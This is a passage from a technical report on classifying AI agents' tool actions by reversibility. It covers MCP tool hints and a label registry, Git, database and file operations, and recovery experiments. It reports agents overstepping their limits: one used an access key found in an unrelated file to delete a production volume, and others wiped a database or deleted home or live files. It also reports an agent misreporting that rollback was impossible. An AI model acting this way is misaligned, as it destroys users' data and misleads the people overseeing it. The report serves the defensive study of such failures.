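Useful hints are also rare. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers in July 2026. Developers had set destructiveHint on 65.8% of them, but the hint has no meaning for a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive. A smaller survey, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found hints of any sort on only 325 of 1,856 tools. The difference in coverage probably comes from the choice of servers, since one publisher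 accounts for a large share of the tools in the census.

### How far hints, labels and a reviewer agree

Waghmare and Sufi have also compiled a public registry that gives a class and a reason for each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It labels 333 tools read-only, 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. An agent with all of these tools would have a reversibility ratio of 0.68, mostly because 333 of them are read-only. Of the 203 tools that change anything, only 31, or about 15%, are restorable. The researchers wrote and checked these draft labels with AI assistance, and each label describes a tool's broadest effect. The registry does not measure how often agents' actual calls are irreversible.

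The researchers then tested how well the hints alone could reproduce these labels, using a fixed rule to convert hints to classes. A read-only tool became R0, any other open-world tool became R4, and the remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints led to R2, because the hints contain nothing about compensation.

Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the class derived from the hints matched the registry's class for 363 and differed for 118. The hints gave the more severe class in 85 cases and the milder one in 33. In 81 of the 118 cases, the hints led to "irreversible" and the registry had a milder class. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from one line of the conversion rule, which treats every change by an open-world tool as irreversible, and a different rule would have produced a different total. The hints also marked ten tools as read-only that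 the registry labels irreversible, which is a more worrying error.

A client that asked for approval from R2 upwards would treat 61 tools differently depending on whether it used the hints or the registry. It would ask about 41 of them only with the hints and about the other 20 only with the registry. Nobody has established the correct class for each tool, so these figures can't be read as counts of false alarms and missed dangers. The figure of 118 measures disagreement between the hints and the registry, either of which may be wrong.

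In a separate check, Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the registry. He rated 148 and left two payment tools unrated because he had too little evidence of how they worked. His rating matched the registry's label for 75 of those 148 tools.

| Registry label | Tools rated | Same class | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 (read-only) | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 (restorable) | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
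| R2 (compensable) | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 (hard to recover) | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 (irreversible) | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

Sufi mostly agreed with the registry at the two ends of the scale, but he kept only one of the 31 restorable labels and moved the other 30 to a more severe class. Waghmare and Sufi trace the disagreements to different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change, who would perform the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. Restorable is the class in which an agent may change things without asking, so its labels most need a second look.

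The match rate of 75 in 148, about 51%, doesn't measure the registry's accuracy either. Sufi is a coauthor of the study, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. Where his rating matches the label, both may contain the same error. Some of the proposed ratings were wrong. For example, the AI system rated a browser's search tool read-only, although the tool has an option that saves the results to a file.

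The figure also depends on the sample, which included every restorable and compensable tool in the registry but only about a tenth of the read-only ones. If the match rates in the table held for the whole registry, about 74% of its labels would match. To measure the labels' accuracy, someone would have to run each tool, attempt the undo and compare the state before and after. Waghmare and Sufi did this for six Git and database tools. They found that the documented undo for the Git commit, which the registry labels restorable, was incomplete in some circumstances.

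## Sorting Git commands, from commit to force push

Git almost never changes what it has already stored, so many commands that look destructive are easy to undo. The main risk is losing work that Git has not stored or the records that lead back to older versions. A command's class depends mostly on which of these it affects.

### What Git stores

A project under Git exists in three places, as described in *Git-Assistant* (Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo, 2026), a paper on a tool that plans Git commands. The *working files* are the ordinary files that people and agents edit. The *index*, or staging area, holds the versions that will go into the next Git commit, and `git add` puts them there. The repository holds the finished Git commits. A file is *tracked* once someone has added it, and *untracked* before that.

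Git names every stored object by a checksum, a long number calculated from the object's contents. For a Git commit, the calculation also covers the author, the date, the message and the names of the commits just before it (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025, *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*), so editing a commit changes its name. Suppose commit B follows commit A, and an agent corrects a typo in A's message. Git writes a new commit, A′, and leaves A unchanged. B still contains A's name as its predecessor, so Git has to write a B′ as well. If a million commits followed A, Git would have to replace all of them.

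A branch pointer, by contrast, can move to a different Git commit. After the typo correction, it points to B′, but A and B are still in the repository. An agent that has B's name can restore the old history by pointing a branch at B. HEAD points to the user's current position, usually through a branch.

### How long an abandoned Git commit survives

According to Git's manual, the *reflog* records when these pointers (branch tips and other references) changed in the local repository, so `HEAD@{2}` means where HEAD pointed two moves ago. Running `git branch rescue HEAD@{2}` creates a new branch there without changing anything else.

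Each clone of a repository has its own reflog. Pushing does not send it, and a new clone starts without the old entries. An agent that works in a temporary container therefore loses its reflog when the container is deleted, even if it pushed all its work.

Abandoned objects also take up space, and the cleanup command `git gc` deletes them after a waiting period. The command's manual gives the default waiting periods and lists what protects an object from deletion: branches, tags, the index, reflogs and remote-tracking branches, which record locally where the remote copy's branches were at the last contact.

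| What expires | Default period |
|---|---|
| Reflog entry that the branch's current history still includes | 90 days |
| Reflog entry that the current history no longer includes | 30 days |
| Object that nothing leads to | 2 weeks since its last modification |

The last two periods usually overlap, so an agent should count on having 30 days to recover a replaced commit, rather than the 44 days they add up to. If the agent writes a Git commit on 1 March and replaces it the same day, the reflog entry can expire on 31 March. By then the commit object is more than two weeks old, so the cleanup that removes the entry may also delete the object.

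By default, Git starts a cleanup only when about 6,700 loose objects have built up, so a quiet repository may keep abandoned work for months. But an agent that tries to free disk space with `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` and then `git gc --prune=now` immediately deletes every object that only the reflog was protecting. Those two commands are irreversible in any repository whose abandoned history someone may still want.

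### Commands that leave the old history in place

`git commit` adds objects and moves the branch forward by one commit. The usual undo is `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back to the previous commit and leaves the files and the index as they are.

`git revert` writes a new Git commit that reverses the changes of an earlier one, and both remain in the history. This is Gray's compensating transaction applied to files. It suits work that colleagues already have, because existing Git commits keep their hashes. The revert is an ordinary Git commit, so the agent can undo it too.

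`git commit --amend` replaces the latest commit, and `git rebase` rewrites a series of commits, for example to combine several into one or move them onto a newer starting point. Both leave the old commits intact, so either command can be undone while the reflog still lists those commits. Git also saves the old tip as ORIG_HEAD before a reset, according to the `git reset` manual, but the next reset overwrites it.

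Deleting a local branch with `git branch -D` removes the pointer and the branch's reflog. If the agent had checked out the branch in that copy of the repository, the work can still be found through HEAD's reflog. Git also prints the hash of the branch's last commit, which can be used to recreate the branch. If the agent never checked out the branch there and nobody saved the hash, someone has to search the unreachable objects, and garbage collection may delete any that are more than two weeks old.

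### Work that Git has never stored

`git reset` has three common modes. Suppose settings.py contains a timeout of 10 seconds in the latest commit and 5 in the one before. The programmer has since changed it to 20 and run `git add`, then changed it to 30 without running `git add` again. The agent then resets to the earlier commit.

| Command | Latest Git commit on the branch | Index | Working file |
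|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reset | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| `git reset --soft HEAD~1` | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| `git reset --mixed HEAD~1` | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The soft reset moves only the branch, and the agent can move it back. The mixed reset, which is the default, also discards the staged version with the 20. `git add` had already stored that version as an object, so a search of unnamed objects may still find it. The agent would have to recognise it by its contents. The hard reset also discards the unstaged version with the 30, which Git never stored.

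A hard reset can also destroy untracked files. An older version of Git's manual stated that any untracked files in the way of a tracked one "are simply deleted". `git reset --keep` is safer because it stops if it would overwrite a local edit, and it has the same result when there are no such edits.

`git clean` deletes untracked files. With `-d` it also goes into untracked folders, and with `-x` it also removes *ignored* files, which the project has configured Git to leave out. Git's manual describes using `-x` to remove build products, which can be regenerated. But projects often ignore local settings files that contain passwords too, and sometimes a small test database. Git has no stored copy of any of these files, so it can't restore them.

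A rebase of 50 Git commits may lose nothing for a month, while a `git clean` that removes one new file immediately loses an afternoon's writing. A list of dangerous commands should probably rank clean above rebase. Some classifiers first run `git status` to look for unsaved work. This helps with a hard reset but is less useful for `git clean -x`, which also deletes ignored files that `git status` does not normally list.

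An agent can protect uncommitted work by running `git stash` before a risky command. This saves changes to tracked files as a special Git commit and restores those files to match the current commit. By default it omits untracked files, so before running `git clean` the agent needs `--include-untracked`, or `--all` to save ignored files too.

The protection ends if the agent later runs `git stash drop`. Git keeps older stashes only as entries in a reflog, and dropping one deletes its entry. Git's manual warns that a dropped stash "cannot be recovered through the normal safety mechanisms" and suggests a search through unnamed objects. That search looks for "WIP", Git's default label, so it can miss a stash saved with a custom description. The 30-day wait doesn't apply either, so a stash that is three weeks old when the agent drops it may disappear at the next cleanup.

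The table gives the class of each local command, assuming the default waiting periods and a copy of the repository that stays on disk.

| Command | What it puts at risk | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `git commit` | Records of an unfinished merge | Restorable if no merge is pending |
| `git revert` | Nothing already in a Git commit | Restorable |
| `git commit --amend`, `git rebase` | The branch's link to the old Git commits | Restorable for about 30 days |
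| `git reset --soft` | The same link | Restorable for about 30 days |
| `git reset --mixed` | Also staged versions | Restorable if every staged version matches its working file or has another copy |
| `git reset --hard` | Also unsaved edits and some untracked files | Irreversible if it would overwrite any; otherwise as for mixed |
| `git clean` | Untracked files | Irreversible without a separate copy |
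| `git stash drop` | The only link to the stash | Restorable if the agent first gives the stash another name |
| `git branch -D` | The branch pointer and its reflog | Restorable if the agent records the tip and acts before a cleanup |

### The recovery experiment

Waghmare and Sufi ran several of these undos in November 2026. The Git state they measured included the branch tip, the index, the working files and the records of any pending merge. They left out the reflog, which an undo always changes by adding its own entry. They ran each scenario with two text files, one in plain ASCII and one in Unicode.

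| Scenario | Undo | Result in both trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Git commit | Soft reset | Restores everything measured |
| Git commit that completes a merge | Soft reset | Restores branch, index and files, but not the merge records |
| Git commit followed by a colleague's | Soft reset to `HEAD~1` | Removes the colleague's from the branch and leaves the agent's |
| The same, with a check of the branch tip | None; the guard defers | Keeps the colleague's |
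| Unstaging a fully staged file | Add it again | Restores the staged version |
| Unstaging a partly staged file | Add it again | Stages the working version instead |

While a merge is waiting to be completed, Git keeps the name of the other branch's tip in a file called MERGE_HEAD, and the draft message and merge settings in two more. Completing the merge creates a commit with two parents and deletes the three files. Undoing that commit with a soft reset keeps the combined text but doesn't restore the files, so if the agent commits again, Git records an ordinary commit with one parent. The failure is easy to overlook because the text is right, but the history no longer shows that the other branch was merged, and the next merge may raise the same conflicts again.

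The information may still be recoverable. An agent could find the abandoned merge commit through the reflog and rebuild MERGE_HEAD, because the commit still records both parents. Waghmare and Sufi tested only the documented undo and do not rule out other methods. An agent could also save the three files before it completes the merge.

The third scenario fails because `HEAD~1` means one commit before the current tip, and the colleague's commit had moved the tip. The undo therefore returned the branch to the state before her commit, not the state before the agent's. This removed her commit from the branch and left the mistake in place, though her file stayed on disk. The guard avoids this by checking that the tip is still the agent's own commit. When the guard defers, the agent can run `git revert` with the name of its mistaken commit, because that name still refers to the same commit however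 many others follow it.

Two short files per scenario can't show how often agents run into these problems, but a single merge failure proves that the Git commit tool isn't always "restorable".

### What a force push removes

The reflog and the abandoned objects help only in the copy that has them, so a push needs separate treatment. According to Git's manual, an ordinary push may only *fast-forward* a branch, which means the remote copy's current tip must be part of the history that replaces it, so the push adds commits without removing any.

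An agent that has pushed a mistake to a shared private branch can push a revert, but the mistake stays visible in the history, so the push is compensable. On a private branch that nobody else uses, the agent can move the branch back to exactly where it was, so the push is restorable. A push to a public repository sends the pushed contents to outsiders, so it is irreversible under Waghmare and Sufi's disclosure rule. This matters most when the contents are sensitive.

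A *force push* skips the fast-forward check, so it can remove commits from a shared branch. Suppose the shared branch `main` contains commit A followed by commit B when an agent clones the repository. A colleague then adds C and pushes it. The agent, which has not fetched C, amends B into B′ and tries to push. Git rejects the push because C is not part of the new history. The agent expected a rejection because it had rewritten a commit that was already on the server, so it runs `git push --force`. `main` now contains A and B′ but not C.

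| Place | `main` points to | What remains of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Server | B′ | Probably both objects until the host's next cleanup, with no branch leading to them |
| Colleague's copy | C | Both, in her ordinary history |
| Agent's copy | B′ | B through the reflog; C never arrived |

The agent can restore B but not C. It knows C's name, because Git prints the old and new tips after a forced update unless the agent has asked for quiet output. The agent can't rebuild the branch from the name without the object, but the colleague or the host can use the name to look for C.

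The colleague can repair the branch in one step:

`git push --force-with-lease=main:B′ origin C:main`

The letters stand for the full hashes of the commits. The command points `main` back to C if `main` still points to B′. The agent can then fetch C and redo its correction as a new commit, D, on top of it, which gives A, B, C and D. If someone has already pushed another commit on top of B′, the command fails, and a person has to combine the two histories.

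This force push is compensable while the colleague still has her copy of commit C and the team accepts using a few minutes of her time. It would have been restorable if the agent had fetched C and kept a branch pointing to it. If her copy was in a temporary container that no longer exists, and the host has deleted its copy, C can't be recovered.

A rule that matches only `--force` misses other commands that can overwrite or delete branches on the server. `git push -f` and `git push origin +main` both force the push. `git push origin :main` deletes the branch on the server, and the fast-forward rule does not apply to deletions. `git push --mirror` makes the server match the agent's copy, so it can force-update or delete many branches at once. `--force` can also overwrite branches the agent did not intend to change, because it applies to everything the push includes, and some configurations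 include every branch whose name exists both locally and on the server.

### Force-with-lease

The repair command used a safer kind of force push. It works as a *compare-and-swap*, an operation that writes a new value only if the current value is the one the writer expects. During the push, Git compares the branch pointer with the expected commit name and leaves the branch unchanged if they differ.

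If the agent uses `--force-with-lease` without giving an expected value, Git uses the remote-tracking branch, which is the agent's local record of where `main` was on the server. In the example, that record is B but the server has C, so the push fails and the colleague's work survives.

The check gives no protection if anything refreshes the note in the meantime. Many code editors run `git fetch` in the background. After such a fetch, the note and the server both have C, so the push succeeds and removes C from the server, even though the agent has never looked at it. Git's manual warns that the option "interacts very badly" with background fetches. An agent can cause the same problem itself by fetching to check the state of the server just before it pushes. The fetch does leave a copy of C on the agent's machine, which makes the loss easier to repair.

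The agent can avoid this by recording the branch tip it started from and naming it in the push, as in `--force-with-lease=main:B`. A background fetch does not change that value. The manual describes the other forms of the option as experimental.

Another option, `--force-if-includes`, works with a plain `--force-with-lease` and checks the local branch's reflog for evidence that the agent has incorporated the remote tip. It has no effect if the lease specifies an expected value or if there is no lease. The check can also pass when the branch being pushed no longer contains the remote work. If the agent pulls C into its branch, then resets to B and amends B, the reflog still shows C, so the check passes and the push removes C from the remote branch.

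Adding `--force` to a `git push --force-with-lease` command turns off the lease check, so a classifier that accepts any push containing `--force-with-lease` would accept an unprotected one. Even when the check is on, it only confirms that nobody has moved the remote branch since the agent last recorded where it pointed. It does not stop an agent that has seen a colleague's work and wrongly decided to discard it. A Git host can refuse forced pushes to chosen branches, whatever options the agent uses.

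### How often people rewrite published history

Rapaport and colleagues searched 111 million public repositories for rewritten Git history. They used Software Heritage, an archive that visits repositories from time to time, and looked for commits that were present at one visit and missing at the next. About 1.22 million repositories, or 1.1%, had lost at least one commit. The researchers traced the changes to 8.7 million commits that someone had altered directly. Alterations across branches totaled 12.5 billion, largely because each direct change also changes the ID of every commit after it.

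Much of this is routine. Branches for proposed changes, which authors commonly tidy before a project accepts them, accounted for 37.57% of the alterations. Branches belonging to Renovate, which updates a project's dependencies, accounted for another 9.56%. But 11.39% were on main branches, where other people expect existing commits to stay unchanged. In repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, the share on main branches was only 1.8%.

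In *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, Mockus (2026) finds far more rewriting in a log of public GitHub activity. Each entry for a push gives the branch's tip before and after. If one push moves a branch from A to B, and the next is recorded as starting from A, someone has probably removed B. By this test, the log contains 166.7 million force pushes in 19.9 million repositories, about a quarter of the 78.1 million in the dataset.

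The gap between 1.1% and 25% comes at least partly from the method. An archive that visits occasionally misses every rewrite that starts and ends between two visits, while the activity log is meant to record each push. The log has missing hours, which can make an ordinary push look forced, but Mockus found only about 440,000 breaks that spanned an outage. A branch deleted and later recreated under the same name would probably count as well. Neither dataset separates agents from people or harmful rewrites from tidying, so the figures can't show how often a force push destroys work that someone wanted.

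### A pushed secret stays disclosed

People also rewrite history to remove passwords and keys they published by mistake. Rapaport and colleagues found removed files with names suggesting secrets in about 75,000 repositories. File names are a rough guide, since "key" can mean many things, but a manual check of a random sample found sensitive contents, including login details and keys for live systems.

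The researchers could find these files because the archive had copied them before their owners removed them. Rewriting cleans one repository but does not change copies held by archives, colleagues or anyone who downloaded the project in the meantime. World of Code, the collection that Mockus compared with the activity log, also never deletes a Git commit.

Such archives are much less dependable for recovering lost work. Mockus counted 72.4 million Git commits that force pushes had apparently removed and that World of Code did not have. To recover one of these, its owner needs a copy of that particular commit, whereas a secret is exposed once any copy reaches the wrong person.

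If an agent pushes a live password to a public repository, it should first have someone revoke and replace the password. Rapaport and colleagues argue that rewriting the history has little point after that. But a customer's medical record can't be revoked. A classifier should treat any push that could publish secrets or personal data as irreversible, even though Git can move the branch back in a second.

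## Sorting database and file changes

Git keeps old versions by default. A database guarantees them only until the transaction commits, and a file system usually keeps none, so an agent needs a separate copy to undo a committed transaction or a file change. In three widely reported incidents from 2026, someone was wrong about which data could safely be deleted or where the backups were.

### How a database discards uncommitted changes

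Suppose an agent opens a transaction and changes a customer's city from Leeds to York. To undo this, the database needs the *before-image*, the row's contents before the change. MySQL's default storage engine, InnoDB, overwrites the row and keeps the before-image in an *undo log*. If the agent sends `ROLLBACK`, InnoDB uses the undo log to restore Leeds. PostgreSQL writes a second version of the row and leaves the Leeds version in the table. After a rollback, PostgreSQL ignores the York version, and a cleanup process later removes it.

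Like the database in the bank transfer, PostgreSQL logs each change before it alters the data files, as its manual page *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains. After a crash, it uses this *write-ahead log* to redo any changes missing from the data files. It doesn't need the log for a rollback because the old row is still in the table.

A *savepoint* marks a place inside a transaction to which the agent can return without abandoning everything. Say an agent corrects 40 addresses and then removes what it believes are 12 duplicate customers:

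```
BEGIN;
UPDATE ...                           (40 rows)
SAVEPOINT before_duplicates;
DELETE ...                           (900 rows)
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT before_duplicates;
COMMIT;
```

The agent sees from the count of 900 that its condition was wrong. It rolls back to the savepoint, which restores the 900 customers, and then commits the 40 corrections. Committing also ends the savepoint, so the agent has to check the count before it commits.

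Even a full rollback leaves some traces. If a new order takes number 5012 from an automatic counter and the agent rolls the order back, the next order usually gets 5013. The missing number matters only to a company whose accountants expect consecutive order numbers.

### Autocommit

PostgreSQL and MySQL use *autocommit* by default, so each statement outside an open transaction commits on its own. If an agent updating one customer's city omits the condition that selects her, it has permanently overwritten every customer's city by the time it reads the row count.

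Waghmare and Sufi tested this with an agent tool for SQLite databases. The tool committed each update before returning its result. A later `ROLLBACK` changed nothing because no transaction was open.

Sending `BEGIN` before an `UPDATE` does not always keep the change uncommitted. A transaction belongs to one database connection, and some tools open a new connection for every call. With these tools, the transaction ends when the first connection closes, and the `UPDATE` in the next call commits on its own. A classifier should treat a change as uncommitted only if the tool is known to keep the same connection between calls, or if the agent sends the whole transaction in one call.

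### Schema changes in PostgreSQL and MySQL

A database's *schema* is its structure, including its tables and their columns. PostgreSQL can run most schema changes inside a transaction, so an agent can drop a column, test the result and roll back. A few commands, such as the one that drops an entire database, can't run inside a transaction.

According to the MySQL manual, a schema change commits any open transaction, as if you had sent `COMMIT` just before the statement. Most of these statements also commit again afterward. The table shows what one sequence of commands does in both systems.

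| Command | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| `START TRANSACTION` | Opens a transaction | Opens a transaction |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test'` | Deletion can still be rolled back | Deletion can still be rolled back |
| `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN note text` | New column can still be rolled back | Commits the deletion, then the new column |
| `ROLLBACK` | Undoes both changes | Undoes nothing |

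The deletion stays in MySQL even if `ALTER TABLE` then fails, for example because the column already exists. MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* advises developers to keep such statements out of their transactions. A classifier therefore has to consider everything a MySQL schema change commits when deciding whether it can be undone. Adding an empty column is easy to undo, but not if it also makes 4,000 mistaken deletions permanent.

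MySQL's documentation calls many of its schema changes "atomic", meaning that a server failure cannot leave them half done, but the user still can't roll them back.

### Classes before and after commit

The table covers cases where no outsider has used the changed data and the agent has permission to write the old data back. "Saved" means the agent copied the data before changing it.

| Change | Before commit | After commit |
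|---|---|---|
| `UPDATE` | Restorable | Restorable if the agent saved the old values |
| `DELETE` | Restorable | Restorable if the agent saved every deleted row, including linked rows in other tables |
| `TRUNCATE` | Restorable in PostgreSQL; MySQL commits at once | Restorable if the agent saved the whole table |
| `DROP TABLE` | Restorable in PostgreSQL; MySQL commits at once | Restorable if the agent saved the rows, structure and access rights |
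| Adding a column | Restorable in PostgreSQL; MySQL commits at once | Restorable until someone stores data in it |
| Dropping a column | Restorable in PostgreSQL; MySQL commits at once | Restorable if the agent saved the column's contents |

Where the agent needed a saved copy and made none, the committed change is compensable at best, and only if a usable backup exists.

The linked rows in the `DELETE` entry are easy to overlook. In many databases, deleting a customer's row automatically deletes her orders too. An agent that saved only the customer's row can restore that row but not the orders.

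`TRUNCATE` empties a whole table faster than `DELETE`, but in MySQL it does not set off delete triggers, which are small programs that the database runs when a `DELETE` removes a row. Some companies use a trigger to copy each deleted row to an archive table, and rows removed with `TRUNCATE` are never copied there.

Developers usually keep schema changes in *migrations*, files of database commands that a tool applies in order. Many migrations come with a reverse version, which restores the structure but not necessarily the contents. If a migration drops a phone number column, its reverse adds the column back empty.

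Version 8 of Prisma, a widely used database tool, labels each operation in a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog. These labels are more useful than one hint for a whole tool, since a program can find the single destructive step among twenty. But they don't show whether an operation can be undone without losing data. Adding a phone number column is additive, but undoing it a week later erases every number that staff have entered since.

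### The SQLite experiment

Waghmare and Sufi tested for that kind of loss in the same SQLite study. They had the tools create a table or update a row, sometimes made a later change as another user would, and then tried an undo. They ran each scenario with two short texts.

| Agent's action | Later change | Attempted undo | Result in both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a table | None | Drop the table | Restores the original state |
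| Creates a table with automatic numbering | None | Drop the table | Leaves an empty internal table |
| Creates a table | New row in it | Drop the table | Restores the original state and erases the new row |
| Creates a table | New row in it | Drop the table only if a guard finds no later change | Defers and keeps the row |
| Updates a row | None | `ROLLBACK` | Changes nothing |
| Updates a row | None | Conditional reverse update | Restores the old value |
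| Updates a row | Different row | Conditional reverse update | Restores the old value and keeps the later change |
| Updates a row | Same row | Conditional reverse update | Changes nothing and keeps the later value |

The third scenario repeats the loss seen with whole-file snapshots, where an exact undo also erased later work.

A *conditional reverse update* puts the old value back only if the agent's value is still there. If an agent has changed the stock of product 7 from 30 to 3 by mistake, the undo is:

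`UPDATE products SET stock = 30 WHERE id = 7 AND stock = 3`

If a warehouse worker has since counted the shelf and entered 28, no row matches and her figure stays. The database checks and writes in one statement, so this should avoid the gap between check and restore that the file guard has, though the experiment did not test that.

The condition is sometimes too strict. If a customer buys one unit after the mistake, the stock falls from 3 to 2 and the undo does nothing, although the right figure is now 29. Adding 27 would correct the stock after a sale, but not after the worker's count. The agent has to know whether the later change was a sale or a new count.

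### Restoring committed data from backups

An agent that saved no old values needs a backup. A shop that backs up its database every hour and receives 200 writes a minute can lose up to an hour of them:

60 minutes × 200 writes = 12,000 writes

That is the worst case for a mistake that stops the database at once, such as dropping it just before the next backup. If the database keeps running, the loss can be larger, because writes continue until someone notices the mistake. Suppose an agent corrupts the price table at 14:50 and a clerk notices at 15:20. The 15:00 backup already contains the wrong prices, so the shop has to use the one from 14:00. Replacing the live database with it discards 80 minutes of work, or 16,000 writes.

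*Point-in-time recovery* restores a database to a chosen moment. The database keeps a full copy of its data and an archive of the write-ahead log. To recover, it replays the log on the copy up to that moment. *Write-Ahead Logging*, an online book chapter on PostgreSQL, explains that this can rebuild any consistent state within the retention window, the period the archive covers.

| Recovery at 15:20 | Writes lost from before 14:50 | Writes lost from after 14:50 |
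|---|---|---|
| Replace the database with the 14:00 backup | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Replace it with its state just before 14:50 | Almost none | 6,000 |
| Rebuild that state as a second database and copy back only the damaged prices | Almost none | Only later changes to those prices |

The third method is usually best for an agent's mistake, since most mistakes damage a small part of a database. It takes more work because someone has to identify the damaged rows.

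*Soft deletion* avoids having to restore the database. A program marks an order as deleted and hides it, and a later cleanup removes it permanently. Until then, clearing the mark brings the order back without affecting anyone else's work. But if the application does the marking, an agent can bypass it by sending `DELETE` straight to the database.

A *snapshot* records the state of a disk at one moment, often by sharing unchanged data with the original. It is quick to make, which is useful just before a risky command, but some providers delete a disk's snapshots along with the disk. A *database branch* similarly starts as a copy of a database and stores only what changes afterward. An agent can try a migration on a branch and delete the branch if the migration goes wrong, or keep an untouched branch as a record of the old data.

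The agent that made the mistake is a poor judge of whether any of these will work. In a 2025 case on Replit, an online programming service, an agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and told the user, Lemkin, that rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked, according to Adversa AI, a security company.

### April 2026: backups in the same volume

PocketOS, the car rental software company, had backups when it lost its database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was working in staging, a separate test environment, when it had a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the cloud provider Railway. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request.

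The agent wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the live database. Recovery depended on the backups surviving the loss of the original, and Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. The database and its backups were gone nine seconds later, and the newest backup Crane could use was three months old.

Other companies have made the same assumption. According to the AI Incident Database, an agent's cleanup command deleted a course platform's database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026. Amazon, the cloud provider, reportedly restored a snapshot later.

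According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Anyone who classified "delete volume" by testing it on the website would have called it restorable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

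Railway also kept disaster-recovery copies at another site, and it recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. The deletion therefore turned out to be compensable, but more than 30 hours after it happened, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Someone classifying an action in advance can count only copies that the owner knows about and can get back on known terms, so "irreversible" was the right label.

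In the meantime, Crane restored the three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

### July 2026: a live database used as a scratch copy

A developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the schema. Within about ten minutes, the database was empty. The AI Incident Database dates the case to 28 July 2026 in *Incident 1676*, which quotes the developer's post.

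The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema and sounds as though it only reads. Older versions of Prisma replay a set of migrations in a *shadow database* to find out what structure they produce. This is a scratch database that the tool empties at the start of every run without asking, on the assumption that nobody will need to recover its contents. That assumption failed because the agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database.

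*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports that Prisma reset all 22 tables in a developer's database. The developer's site lost its users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared completely because the migrations were out of date and did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

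A list of dangerous command names would probably have missed `migrate diff`. A rule that checks arguments could catch it by accepting the command only when the shadow address belongs to a disposable database that the team created. Prisma recommends creating a new database for each task that needs one. The agent may then reset that database freely, but must ask before it resets any other.

Madden argues that Prisma 8 removes the cause of the danger. It calculates migrations by comparing two versions of the schema offline, so it needs no shadow database. This would have prevented the July accident. Prisma 8 also stores a version marker in each database and won't run a migration that starts from a different version. The marker gives weaker protection against confusing two databases, because a live database and its test copy often have the same version, and a migration meant for one would then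 run on the other.

### Deleting and moving files

Deleting a file removes its name and marks its space on the disk as free. The contents may survive until something overwrites them, so recovery programs sometimes get them back. Recovery is much less likely on a solid-state drive, because the operating system reports free blocks to the drive, which may then erase them. The CyberSec Guru describes a case in which an agent deleted files and recovery programs could still list their names, but the contents were all zeros. A classifier shouldn't treat a deletion as reversible just because recovery programs exist.

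| Action | Class |
|---|---|
| Move a file to a holding folder on the same disk | Restorable if no other file there has the same name |
| Delete or overwrite a file | Restorable if the agent can read a separate copy, otherwise irreversible |
| Delete a link but not what it points to | Restorable if the agent recorded where the link pointed |
| Delete a folder and everything in it | The worst class among all the files the command can reach |

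The desktop's recycle bin is a holding folder, but `rm` and most scripts bypass it. Moving files can also destroy them. If an agent uses `mv` to move ten files one at a time into a folder called `archive` that does not exist, the command renames the first file to `archive` and then overwrites it with each later file, so only the tenth remains. The agent should confirm that the folder exists before moving anything.

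The last entry in the table depends on what the command can reach, which may be far more than the intended folder. In December 2025, according to Docker, a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The shell replaces `~/` with the path of the user's home folder, so the command deleted that too. A classifier has to work out the full path of every argument before it assigns a class.

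Links make this harder, because a path that appears to be inside a folder can lead out of it. A *symbolic link* is an entry that points to another file or folder. Windows also has *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. Deleting a link leaves its target intact, but following the link and deleting what is there destroys the target's contents. On Linux, `rm -r` removes symbolic links inside a folder without following them, but a script that an agent writes may follow them.

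A *hard link* is a second name for the same file. If someone deletes one name, the contents remain under the other. A hard link is not a backup, though, because a program that overwrites the file in place changes the contents under both names, and the old version is lost.

### September 2026: 48,000 files outside the folder

The developer who lost about 48,000 files had asked Claude Code to update a mirror, a second copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account.

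The mirror contained 614 junctions. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there, but left the junctions themselves intact. According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the mirror and 48,218 from the live project. It deleted the live files in 103 seconds, and the agent told the developer only after the script had finished.

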